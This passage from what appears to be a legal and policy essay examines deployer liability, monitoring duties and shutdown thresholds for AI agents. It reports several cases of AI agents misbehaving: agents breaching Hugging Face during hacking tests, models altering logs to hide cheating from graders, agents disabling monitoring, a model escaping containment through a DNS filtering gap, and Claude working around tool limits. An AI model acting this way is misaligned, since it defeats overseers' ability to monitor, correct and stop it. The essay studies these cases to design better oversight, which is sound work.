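Strict liability may not deter the worst disasters either. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model with a 1% risk of causing a trillion dollars' damage, or release it in a more profitable way with a 1% risk of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer option. Under a negligence rule, choosing the safer option might save it from liability altogether.

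Many scholars would combine the two systems. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, want different rules for different kinds of AI harm. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes a scheme modelled on workers' compensation for some uses and would keep existing tort and fiduciary rules for financial and legal advice. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

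Congress could change that. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make them liable even if they had taken reasonable care. A separate Senate discussion draft would allow both kinds of claim against developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

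Deployers get less attention. In its summary of another bill, the AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee says deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. That doesn't seem to cover the print shop's owner, who only left her agent running.

Strict liability would help the client most with Monday's order, or with a later order that went through despite real precautions. If courts recognise a duty to prevent financial loss, strict liability would matter much less for Friday's order, because an owner who changed nothing after Monday would be negligent anyway.

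### Judging Tuesday after Friday

Jurors already know what an AI agent did when they judge the deployer's earlier decision to keep it running. Knowing that something happened makes people think it was more predictable than it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. Deployers will argue that this bias makes any decision to carry on look reckless.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects negligence judgments in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). One group of participants read evidence from an administrative hearing and decided whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter, in case debris caught under it and flooded nearby property. Another group read much the same evidence as part of a trial. They knew a flood had happened and decided whether the city had been negligent not to hire the operator. Both groups were told to treat the operator as necessary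 if a flood was more than 10% likely, a simple form of Hand's formula.

In the first group, 24% thought the precaution necessary, while 57% of the group that knew about the flood found the city negligent. The judge warned jurors in a third group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other ways events could have turned out, but this made no significant difference.

Later experiments found similar effects in other cases. Susan and Gary LaBine (1996) asked people to judge a therapist who had treated a potentially dangerous patient. Of those told that the patient later attacked someone, 24% found the therapist negligent, compared with 9% of those not told what happened and 6% of those told there was no violence. Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne (1999) used a case closer to a deployer's, in which a railway wanted to keep running trains on a hazardous mountain track. About a third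 of those who didn't know of an accident would have made the railway stop. Of those who knew that a train had derailed, about two thirds would have made it pay punitive damages.

Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016) found that judges also show hindsight bias, in a study of how German judges assess negligence. But Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich (2011) found little sign of it when American judges decided whether police had good enough grounds for a search, perhaps because detailed case law guides those decisions. Markus Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń (2023) confirmed in ten experiments that a bad outcome makes people think harm was more probable and the defendant more negligent. They also tested three ways of reducing the effect, some of which looked promising.

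None of this excuses the print shop's owner, because she read Monday's confirmation before Friday's order and jurors don't need hindsight to see the danger. Hindsight bias is a more serious problem when a warning was weak or one of many. After an accident, the alert that preceded it stands out, and people forget the others that came to nothing. Plaintiffs should have to show what the alert looked like when it arrived, and defendants should be able to show how many similar alerts had been false alarms.

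A deployer can protect itself by recording, at the time, why it thinks the agent is safe enough to keep running, or by setting a numerical stopping rule in advance. If it writes nothing down, jurors have little evidence for judging the decision except what happened next. The record can also help plaintiffs if it shows that the deployer never considered the risk.

The LaBines' results also suggest that a good outcome can make people slightly too lenient. If Wednesday and Thursday pass without an incident, an owner may conclude that she was right to carry on after Tuesday, although two quiet days are very weak evidence for that.

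OpenAI's concession about early signals also depends on hindsight. To judge the June 27 advice fairly, a jury would need to know how often scanning in earlier hacking tests had been harmless.

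## What must a deployer monitor?

Much of the law on AI agents depends on what a deployer knew, and deployers have a good deal of control over that. If the print shop's owner reads her agent's orders every evening, she will find the client's login on Monday. After that, she risks punitive damages if she keeps running the agent, and she may ratify the order if she keeps the paper. If she never reads the orders, the client can usually prove only negligence.

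Negligence law gives the shop's owner some reason to check on the agent, because a court may find that a careful owner would have done so. That reason is weak when victims don't notice the harm or can't trace it to the agent, and weaker still when the misbehaviour is profitable. She would soon notice an order that wasted the shop's own money, but she has less reason to look for one charged to the client, since it gives her free paper.

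Lawyers sometimes tell companies to be careful about what they write down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes guidance from the legal publisher FindLaw, whose example of a risky document is an engineer's email telling a supervisor about a possible design fault. The paper concludes that companies will tend to suppress records of danger unless the law requires them to keep such records and outsiders examine them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), this already happens in cyber insurance, where companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

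### People who would rather not know

Economists have measured how readily people avoid inconvenient facts even when they have no legal reason to. The standard experiment comes from Kuang, Dana and Weber's *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). One participant, the dictator, chose between option A, which paid her $6 and an anonymous stranger $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. When dictators could see all the amounts, 74% chose B.

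Other dictators could see only their own payments. A coin toss had decided whether the stranger's amounts were as above or swapped. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. Dictators could find out for free by clicking a button. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 44% didn't click, and that 86% of those chose A. Among dictators who clicked and learned that A would hurt the stranger, only 25% chose it.

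Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether some people stayed ignorant just because they couldn't be bothered to click. They replaced the button with two folders, so that looking and not looking took the same effort, and made sure that the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. Where A hurt the stranger, fair choices fell from 78% with full information to 22% when dictators could stay ignorant, compared with a fall from 74% to 37% in the original experiment. The replication had only 54 participants, about half of them dictators, so its percentages are rough.

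*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) gives a better idea of the size of the effect, combining 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. On average, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. That drop is less than half the one in the original experiment, but still large given that the information was free.

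Spiekermann mentions a more charitable explanation, that some people sincerely think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. If so, an explicit duty to look may work better on deployers than an appeal to conscience, because it requires the step they would otherwise think optional. The experiments can't show how large the effect is in business, because participants didn't risk a lawsuit by looking or a spreading fault by not looking.

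People can also distance themselves from wrongdoing by giving vague orders. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six. In the first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or had a program do it. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. That fell to about 75% among people who wrote a rule for each possible roll, about 50% among those who chose example data to train the program, and about 15% among those who only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results were nearly the same among those who did.

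Participants had to tell the program to report a one as a six if they wanted to cheat by writing rules, but with the dial they only had to turn it towards profit. The dial may have exaggerated the difference, since its seven settings made it easy to choose one in the middle.

Using a machine didn't always make people more dishonest. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from a language model than from a human. But GPT-4 complied with 93% of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, while humans complied with 42%, even though they could earn a bonus by complying, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the study. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models may refuse more often.

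A deployer's log should include the instructions an agent received as well as what it did. An owner who tells her agent to get paper as cheaply as possible, whatever it takes, may be asking for something she would never have written as a rule. If the log recorded only the agent's purchases, the agent would look solely responsible.

### Article 26 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains one of the most detailed monitoring duties for deployers, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Deployers of high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions for use, and keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months.

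A deployer must suspend the system if it has "reason to consider" that using it as instructed may create a risk, broadly one to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay. "Reason to consider" requires less than knowledge, so a deployer probably can't avoid these duties by leaving alarming log entries unread. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator.

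Deployers do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in June EU lawmakers postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

Even then, the article won't cover many agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product that certain EU safety laws regulate, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or the administration of justice. The duties would therefore generally apply to an agent that screens job applicants. They wouldn't apply to the print shop's purchasing agent or to OpenAI's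 hacking tests.

The article suits agents poorly even where it applies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act works best for systems whose limits and risks are fairly stable after deployment. A provider can warn that a screening program makes more mistakes with unusual CVs, but can't list everything an agent might do with a password it finds in an inbox.

The duty to suspend also has an odd gap because it refers to risks from using a system according to its instructions. A deployer that gave its agent more access than the instructions allowed could therefore argue that it didn't have to stop. It would already have broken the separate duty to follow the instructions, but that would do little to protect the next person harmed.

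The article doesn't say how often anyone must read the logs, either. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often can't prove that these policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Directors who don't ask

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law gives directors a duty of oversight called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Delaware's Supreme Court restated the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders must prove bad faith, not just carelessness, and for years judges dismissed most of these claims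 early.

In 2015, ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria in the two preceding years. But the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject, and did not require managers to pass on such reports. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed. The court reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that the board still had to keep itself informed even if the factories followed government hygiene rules.

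A Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. One 737 MAX had crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019, killing 157. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and that after the first crash it accepted managers' assurances that the plane was safe and treated the accident largely as a public relations problem. The judge held that the shareholders had adequately alleged both the lack of a reporting system and the failure to act on a red flag. The case settled for $237.5 million.

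The five months between the two Boeing crashes are a much graver version of the print shop's Tuesday, because senior people had a serious warning and could have grounded the planes. Once Boeing's directors had the first warning, it was their job to find out whether another plane might crash, even if they didn't know that one would.

Control over AI agents is surely mission critical for a company whose main business is building them. OpenAI says its foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that OpenAI had no monitoring system at all. The *Marchand* decision suggests the narrower question of whether managers had to pass warnings like those of May to July 2026 up to that committee. OpenAI's account suggests that even the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't learned how significant those warnings were.

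In 2023 a Delaware judge extended oversight duties to McDonald's officers within their areas of responsibility. A head of security could therefore have an oversight duty that covers alerts that never reach the board.

These duties do little for victims, however, because shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The claims are also better suited to breaches of law than to ordinary business risks. In 2022 a judge dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because the shareholders hadn't shown that the company itself broke the law. Directors could rely less on that argument if their company's own agent had done the hacking.

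### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Companies can also ignore warnings when nobody benefits from ignoring them. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, switched on new trading software. A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and obsolete code on that server kept sending orders to the market. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

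The Securities and Exchange Commission described the failure in an October 2013 order. On the morning of the failure, an internal system at Knight began sending a group of staff automated emails at about 8:01, referring to an error in the obsolete code. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but nobody acted on them. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Knight also had no adequate procedure for responding once trading began. Its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

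Knight paid a $12 million penalty under a rule that requires brokers to have risk controls before they send orders to an exchange. The regulator didn't have to prove that anyone knew about the fault, because inadequate controls were themselves a violation.

Knight lost its own money, so it had a strong incentive to read the emails. Changing deployers' incentives will therefore not be enough unless a monitoring duty also deals with ordinary neglect.

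### What a useful duty would contain

Knight had a record of the fault, but no one was reading it. Blue Bell's managers read the test results but didn't tell the board. At OpenAI in June, responders read the alert but had no deadline for ruling out a serious problem. A useful duty would have to require the deployer to keep logs, review them at a stated rate, send alerts to someone with the power to stop the agent, and set a time limit for that person to decide.

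The logs should show the agent's instructions, permissions, actions and any approvals it received. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) would require whoever controls the logging to keep these records in a form that reveals tampering. Tampering is a realistic concern, since OpenAI found that models involved in the Hugging Face breach had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from automated graders. The attempts it saw didn't affect the records that its graders and monitors ultimately used.

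An agent also shouldn't be the only check on itself. DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. A second AI model can help, but may share the first one's weaknesses. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine, later with a second agent acting as its chief executive. Results improved in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

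Someone must then read the logs often enough to find problems. Suppose four of the print shop's 500 orders are bad, which matches the 0.8% rate of the best model in Gray Swan's tests. If the owner checks a random share *s* of all orders, the formula for repeated runs puts her chance of catching at least one of the four at about:

1 − (1 − *s*)^4

If the rate of bad orders stays the same, the shop will place an average of 1 / (0.008 × *s*) orders by the time she catches a bad one.

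| Share of orders checked | Chance of catching at least one of four bad orders | Average number of orders up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 34% | 1,250 |
| 25% | 68% | 500 |
| 50% | 94% | 250 |
| 100% | 100% | 125 |

A random 10% check would probably miss all four. An automatic rule that flags any order on an account other than the shop's own would catch every misuse of the client's login, with almost no effort. But such rules catch only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought of, so random checks are still worth doing.

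The right rate of monitoring depends on the agent. DeBardeleben suggests setting controls according to the possible harm, the uncertainty about the action, how easily someone could undo it, and how likely the institution is to notice a failure. The last factor justifies close checks on the client's account, because the owner might otherwise not learn of a failure until the client reads its bill.

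An alert is useful only if the person who receives it can act on it. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who work on AI governance in companies that use many agents. The interviewees feared agents that keep giving themselves new tasks when no identifiable person is responsible for switching them off. One asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Naming an owner for each agent is an easy precaution and makes it harder for a company to argue later that a warning went to the wrong person.

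Without a deadline, a deployer can keep running the agent for as long as it says it is still investigating. Australian officials kept Robodebt going for another year in this way, by never having the unfavourable draft advice on it finalised.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has adopted many of these elements since the breach. Its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions now also covers the training and testing of its frontier models. When a monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If the teams can't "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

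The most important change is that the new rule requires staff who are unsure to rule out a real problem before letting a run continue. The on-call staff in June could hardly have done that after tracing the scanning to the agents.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems early on July 11, so the page would have come by early July 10, nine days before the alert that led OpenAI to shut down the tests. A day's notice could have made a great difference, because the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrative access across several.

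The claim is plausible, because the models often wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But the claim concerns an incident OpenAI had already studied in detail, and monitoring that catches a known pattern may miss a new one. Agents may also disable the monitoring, as some of OpenAI's internal agents have done. The company's report on the breach gives no false-alarm rate for the new system, so outsiders can't judge whether staff will still take its alerts seriously after a few months.

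The time allowed between detecting a problem and making a decision should depend on how much damage the agent can do in that time. A one-hour limit is shorter than the five and a half hours OpenAI took on July 19, but it would have been too long for Knight Capital, which lost its money in 45 minutes. If an agent can do a great deal of damage within the limit, the system should stop it automatically and let people decide afterwards whether to restart it.

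### Making it worthwhile to look

The most direct way to address the incentive problem is to require deployers to monitor their agents whether or not anyone suspects trouble. A regulator could then act against a company that doesn't monitor, even before its agents hurt anyone. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) credits the rules for nuclear energy with preventing "strategic overlooking" of risks and making liability more predictable. But a precise rule would soon be out of date, and a company could comply with a vague one by producing reports that nobody reads. The regulator would also need staff who can tell real monitoring from paperwork.

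Courts could instead hold missing logs against the company that should have kept them. Yao suggests that missing or selective logs could shift the burden of proof to the company or justify an adverse inference, which lets jurors assume that the evidence would have hurt the company. This goes further than current American practice. The federal rule on lost electronic evidence allows that inference only if a party destroyed or lost the evidence intending to deprive its opponent of it. The rule also applies only to evidence that the party should have kept because it expected a lawsuit, and it does not cover logs that a deployer never recorded.

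A stronger rule would need to limit what jurors may infer from a missing log. It seems fair for them to assume that the log would have shown the agent placing the disputed order, because the deployer could easily have kept it. But assuming that the deployer knew about the order would be unfair, since nobody could have learned of it from a log that didn't exist. The inference should also apply only to whoever controlled the logging, as Yao proposes. Otherwise the print shop could lose its case because its provider deleted a file.

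These rules press deployers to look for problems, but a deployer that finds one may still prefer not to disclose it. Safe harbours encourage disclosure by offering lighter treatment in return. The version in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would reduce or waive penalties for companies that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

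The US Environmental Protection Agency has run a scheme like this since the 1990s. A company can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days. Repeat violations don't qualify, and the agency can still take away whatever the company gained by breaking the rules. On those terms, a safe harbour would help the print shop's owner if she reported Monday's order and removed the password, but not if she waited and reported Friday's.

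It should cover fines and punitive damages but not the client's claim for $4,000, because otherwise the client would lose money as a result of the owner's honesty.

Some proposals use the same name for something different. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect participating developers from tort claims when users misuse their models, possibly only below a limit such as $500 million in property damage. That would encourage developers to join a private oversight scheme, but it wouldn't specifically reward them for finding and reporting an agent's misbehaviour. Developers would still be liable for their own use of their models, so the proposal wouldn't have protected OpenAI in July. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification, and recommends easy anonymous reporting of incidents to a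 government database. Anonymous reports would help other deployers learn about a fault, but wouldn't help a victim find out whom to sue.

A duty to monitor looks like the best starting point, because an adverse inference matters only once somebody sues, and a safe harbour has no effect unless someone monitors the agent. The inference would then help victims enforce the duty, and the safe harbour would make it less risky for deployers to admit what they found.

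### What monitoring costs

Monitoring takes staff time, and how much depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, and one of those tasks involves serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90% of bad tasks and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will raise about 101 alerts a day, and on average fewer than one will be real. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take about 50 hours a day. Staff will start closing alerts unread, as Knight's staff did with their emails.

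If the company cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, it gets about 11 alerts and needs less than six hours to review them. But a less sensitive monitor may miss more real incidents, so the company should record why it made the change.

Many companies would first have to find out which agents they have. Elsayed and Jones report that some companies have thousands, many built by employees without technical training. Nearly everyone they interviewed wanted an inventory first. In a survey of 370 executives, 76.1% rated audit trails critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and benefits from this demand, but Knight's losses suggest the concern is reasonable.

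Privacy is harder to deal with because the most useful logs are also the most intrusive. The print shop's logs would contain clients' emails and everything employees typed to the agent. Article 26 makes the retention period subject to data protection law and requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers can limit who reads the logs and delete them on a fixed schedule, removing the full text sooner than the list of actions.

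The owner of a print shop can't keep someone on call all night, so it would be unreasonable to hold her to a monitoring duty written for OpenAI. She needs a log kept by the provider, a spending limit, and a message to her phone when an order exceeds the limit or uses an unfamiliar account. Those orders should wait for her approval, so that none goes through while she is asleep. She could check a few of the other orders each week.

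A law that requires small deployers to monitor their agents should also require providers to supply logs, alerts and a way to stop the agent, because a provider can build these once for all its customers at a far lower cost than each customer could alone. If a small deployer then switched off the alerts or approved every order without reading it, the deployer would be responsible for that.

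## When should an agent be stopped, and when may it restart?

Staff who read an alert in time still have to decide whether it justifies stopping the agent, often at night and with only some of the facts. A shutdown threshold settles part of that question in advance. It is a condition under which the deployer must stop or restrict the agent. EU law sets such a threshold by requiring deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have "reason to consider" that it may create a risk, but each deployer must work out how much misbehaviour counts as a reason.

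### Thresholds by kind and by rate

Some acts are so serious that a single case should meet the threshold for stopping an agent. Examples include using someone else's password, attacking an outsider's computer, breaking out of a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and tampering with logs. A well-behaved agent almost never does these things, so one case is strong evidence that something is wrong with the agent or its set-up. The next case may also do more damage than the deployer can repair. Log tampering belongs on the list even when it harms nobody, because the deployer can't count an agent's other mistakes once it has edited the record.

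Deployers should judge ordinary mistakes by how often they happen. If the print shop's agent orders the wrong weight of paper once, the owner learns little, since human clerks make that mistake too. She should worry if it happens in one order out of ten.

A deployer has to decide in advance which acts belong in which group, and some are hard to classify. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. It also describes a case that seems much more serious, in which Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw. In all of these cases, the agent worked around something that was supposed to stop it. A deployer that relies on such limits to keep the agent safe should probably act on the first workaround, however small.

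Failed attempts should count as well, since the agent may have failed only by luck. Before OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, three attempts to reach outside addresses through its rebuilt package service had failed. If staff had noticed them, a threshold that counted attempts would have kept the tests paused.

### Restricting an agent without shutting it down

When a threshold is crossed, a deployer may only need to restrict the agent rather than shut it down completely, for example by taking away a password, cutting off its internet access, lowering its spending limit or requiring approval for each action. The print shop's agent had used a password it came across, so removing the client's login from the inbox would probably have been enough.

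When an agent has just defeated one restriction, a deployer has much less reason to trust another. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment in September 2026 through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. After an escape like that, the deployer should stop the agent completely until someone can explain how it got out, because closing that gap doesn't show whether there are others.

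OpenAI's kill switch also failed during that incident. A deployer that has never tried to stop its agent in the middle of a task doesn't know whether it can, or what the agent would leave behind, such as a half-finished payroll run or a database with only some of its records moved. It could find out by running occasional drills.

### A worked example

Suppose a wholesaler's agent handles supplier orders. Each task saves $8 of staff time. A serious incident costs $50,000 on average, including what other people lose. The agent is worth running as long as its rate of serious incidents stays below:

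$8 / $50,000 = 1.6 per 10,000 tasks

This resembles Learned Hand's test for negligence, with the whole value of the agent as the burden of stopping it.

Before the agent starts, the wholesaler expects one serious incident per 10,000 tasks, but isn't sure. It can describe that uncertainty with a gamma distribution, a standard choice for the rates of rare events. A distribution with shape 1 and rate 10,000 treats the wholesaler as if it had already watched 10,000 tasks and seen one incident. New experience adds to those two numbers:

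estimated rate = (1 + incidents) / (10,000 + tasks)

After 5,000 tasks, the wholesaler compares the estimate with 1.6.

| Serious incidents in 5,000 tasks | Estimated rate per 10,000 | Expected gain or loss per task | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | $4.67 gain | Continue |
| 1 | 1.33 | $1.33 gain | Continue |
| 2 | 2.00 | $2.00 loss | Stop |
| 3 | 2.67 | $5.33 loss | Stop |

So the rule is to stop at the second incident. That threshold depends heavily on how confident the wholesaler was in its starting estimate. If it had started with the same estimate but ten times the confidence, as if it had already seen ten incidents in 100,000 tasks, it would not have stopped until the seventh incident. A manager who wants to keep the agent can therefore raise the threshold by claiming afterwards to have been more confident at the start. To prevent this, the wholesaler should write down the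 starting estimate, and the evidence for it, before the first task.

Writing down a threshold creates a legal risk. American courts generally let jurors hear about a company's own safety rules as evidence of what care was reasonable, although breaking such a rule isn't automatically negligent. A wholesaler that promised to stop at two and carried on to four would have difficulty justifying that decision.

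### How many clean tasks before a restart?

After two incidents the wholesaler stops the agent and makes a repair. It now wants to know whether the repair worked. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: if nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To get that figure under 1.6 per 10,000, the wholesaler needs:

3 / 0.00016 = 18,750 clean tasks

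The deployer has to run those tasks without putting anyone at risk, for example by having a person approve each order the agent proposes. At a minute each, the approvals would take about 312 hours, or nearly eight weeks of one employee's time. The print shop handles 500 orders a year, so it would need more than 37 years to complete that many tasks. A provider with 1,000 customers like the print shop could reach the same number in about two weeks, if those customers gave the agent similar work and access.

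The test is also hard to pass for agents that are worth running. One such agent, with a true rate of one incident per 10,000 tasks, has only a 15% chance of completing 18,750 tasks without an incident. A single incident during the test raises the requirement to about 29,650 tasks. In practice, the rule lets only agents with incident rates far below break-even restart.

A softer standard would keep the earlier formula and allow a restart once the estimate falls back to 1.6. That takes only 3,750 clean tasks, but the chance that the true rate is below break-even is then only about 58%. This may be good enough if the wholesaler bears the loss and can undo most mistakes. If strangers bear it, the stricter test is easier to justify, because the agent has already hurt people twice and endangers nobody while it is off.

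### Where the arithmetic breaks down

If one incident in a hundred costs $5 million instead of $50,000, the average cost nearly doubles and the break-even rate falls to 0.8 per 10,000. That is below the wholesaler's starting estimate, so the wholesaler should never have switched the agent on. It wouldn't discover this mistake by running the agent, because 5,000 tasks would almost certainly include no incident of that size. When the harm is a death or an irreversible leak of medical records, a deployer shouldn't wait for incidents to accumulate. It needs a rule that stops the agent after one incident of that kind, and preferably after an attempt or near miss.

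The calculation also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. The wholesaler gets the $8, but other people may bear the $50,000 loss. A client who never agreed to this bargain will take little comfort in its paying off overall. The objection loses most of its force if the wholesaler compensates every victim in full. But if only half the victims notice and claim, a wholesaler that counts only its expected payouts will put the cost of an incident at $25,000 and the break-even rate at 3.2, so it will keep the agent running after three incidents.

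The incident count can also be too low. On July 30 Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If the wholesaler's monitor catches only two incidents in five, one known incident after 5,000 tasks implies a rate of 1.67, and the wholesaler should already have stopped the agent.

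Clean tasks are weak evidence if the agent behaves better or worse when it thinks it is being tested. In the incidents reported in July and August, Anthropic's models initially believed that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that they may have interpreted later signs of the real internet in a way that preserved this belief. They then did real damage in what they took for an exercise. Approving the agent's ordinary work one order at a time avoids some of this problem because the work is real, though the agent may still notice that someone is checking.

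Updates cause another problem, because providers often replace a model before anyone could run 18,750 tasks on it. If the wholesaler treats the new version as a new agent, the estimate goes back to one per 10,000, which is below break-even, and the agent may restart at once without any testing. Any deployer could then erase a bad record by installing an update. A better rule is for the new version to inherit the old one's record unless the deployer can show that the change removed the cause. The deployer could show this by taking the client's password out of the inbox, but not by citing a release note that says the new version behaves better.

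### Drug trials and the 737 MAX

Medical researchers had to decide when to stop a trial long before anyone ran AI agents. In a large drug trial, a committee of doctors and statisticians who don't work for the sponsor reviews the results while the trial is running. The trial plan sets out when the committee will do this and how large a difference between the groups would normally lead it to recommend stopping. The sponsor and the treating doctors usually don't see these interim results, so they can't argue with them or explain them away.

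In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared several of these drugs with a placebo. In 1989, on its monitoring board's advice, the trial stopped using two of them because more patients were dying on those drugs than on placebo. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so a doctor watching one patient at a time had good reason to think they were working.

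The plan fixes the dates because checking often raises the chance of a false alarm. If researchers test a useless drug five times as data accumulate, each time with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Trials therefore often require stronger evidence at early checks than at late ones. The wholesaler would have the same problem if it updated its estimate after every task instead of waiting for 5,000. A single incident anywhere in the first 2,500 tasks would then push the estimate over the limit, and an agent with an acceptable rate of one incident per 10,000 tasks has a 22% chance of at least one in that period.

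Many clinical trials require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. Deployers should adopt the same rule. They have even more reason to do so, because the people an agent harms, unlike patients in a trial, generally haven't consented.

The 737 MAX had no such committee. On November 7, 2018, after the first crash that October, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive cautioning pilots to review what to do if the nose dropped without their command. According to Aerospace America (2019), the directive did not mention MCAS, the automated system that investigators later implicated in both crashes. *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (Koenig, 2019) reported that the FAA's risk analysis, which FlightGlobal dates to December 3, estimated about 15 more fatal crashes over the next few decades if Boeing didn't fix the system.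 The FAA let the planes keep flying until March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight.

Fifteen crashes over thirty years would average one every two years, which gives about a one in eight chance of another crash in the fourteen weeks between the analysis and the Ethiopian flight. The FAA could fairly have estimated a lower chance, because the fleet was still small and the estimate assumed no fixes, while the FAA had warned pilots and Boeing was working on new software. Still, Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that published the analysis, said he didn't know why the FAA hadn't grounded the plane once it had those results.

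Like the FAA, a deployer might warn users and keep going while engineers prepare a repair. That can be reasonable for a short time, but it needs a date on which the agent stops if the repair isn't ready. Someone also has to estimate the chance of another incident before that date, rather than over the life of the product.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Both companies have stopped some of their agents after serious incidents. They mostly chose their conditions for stopping and restarting after the event.

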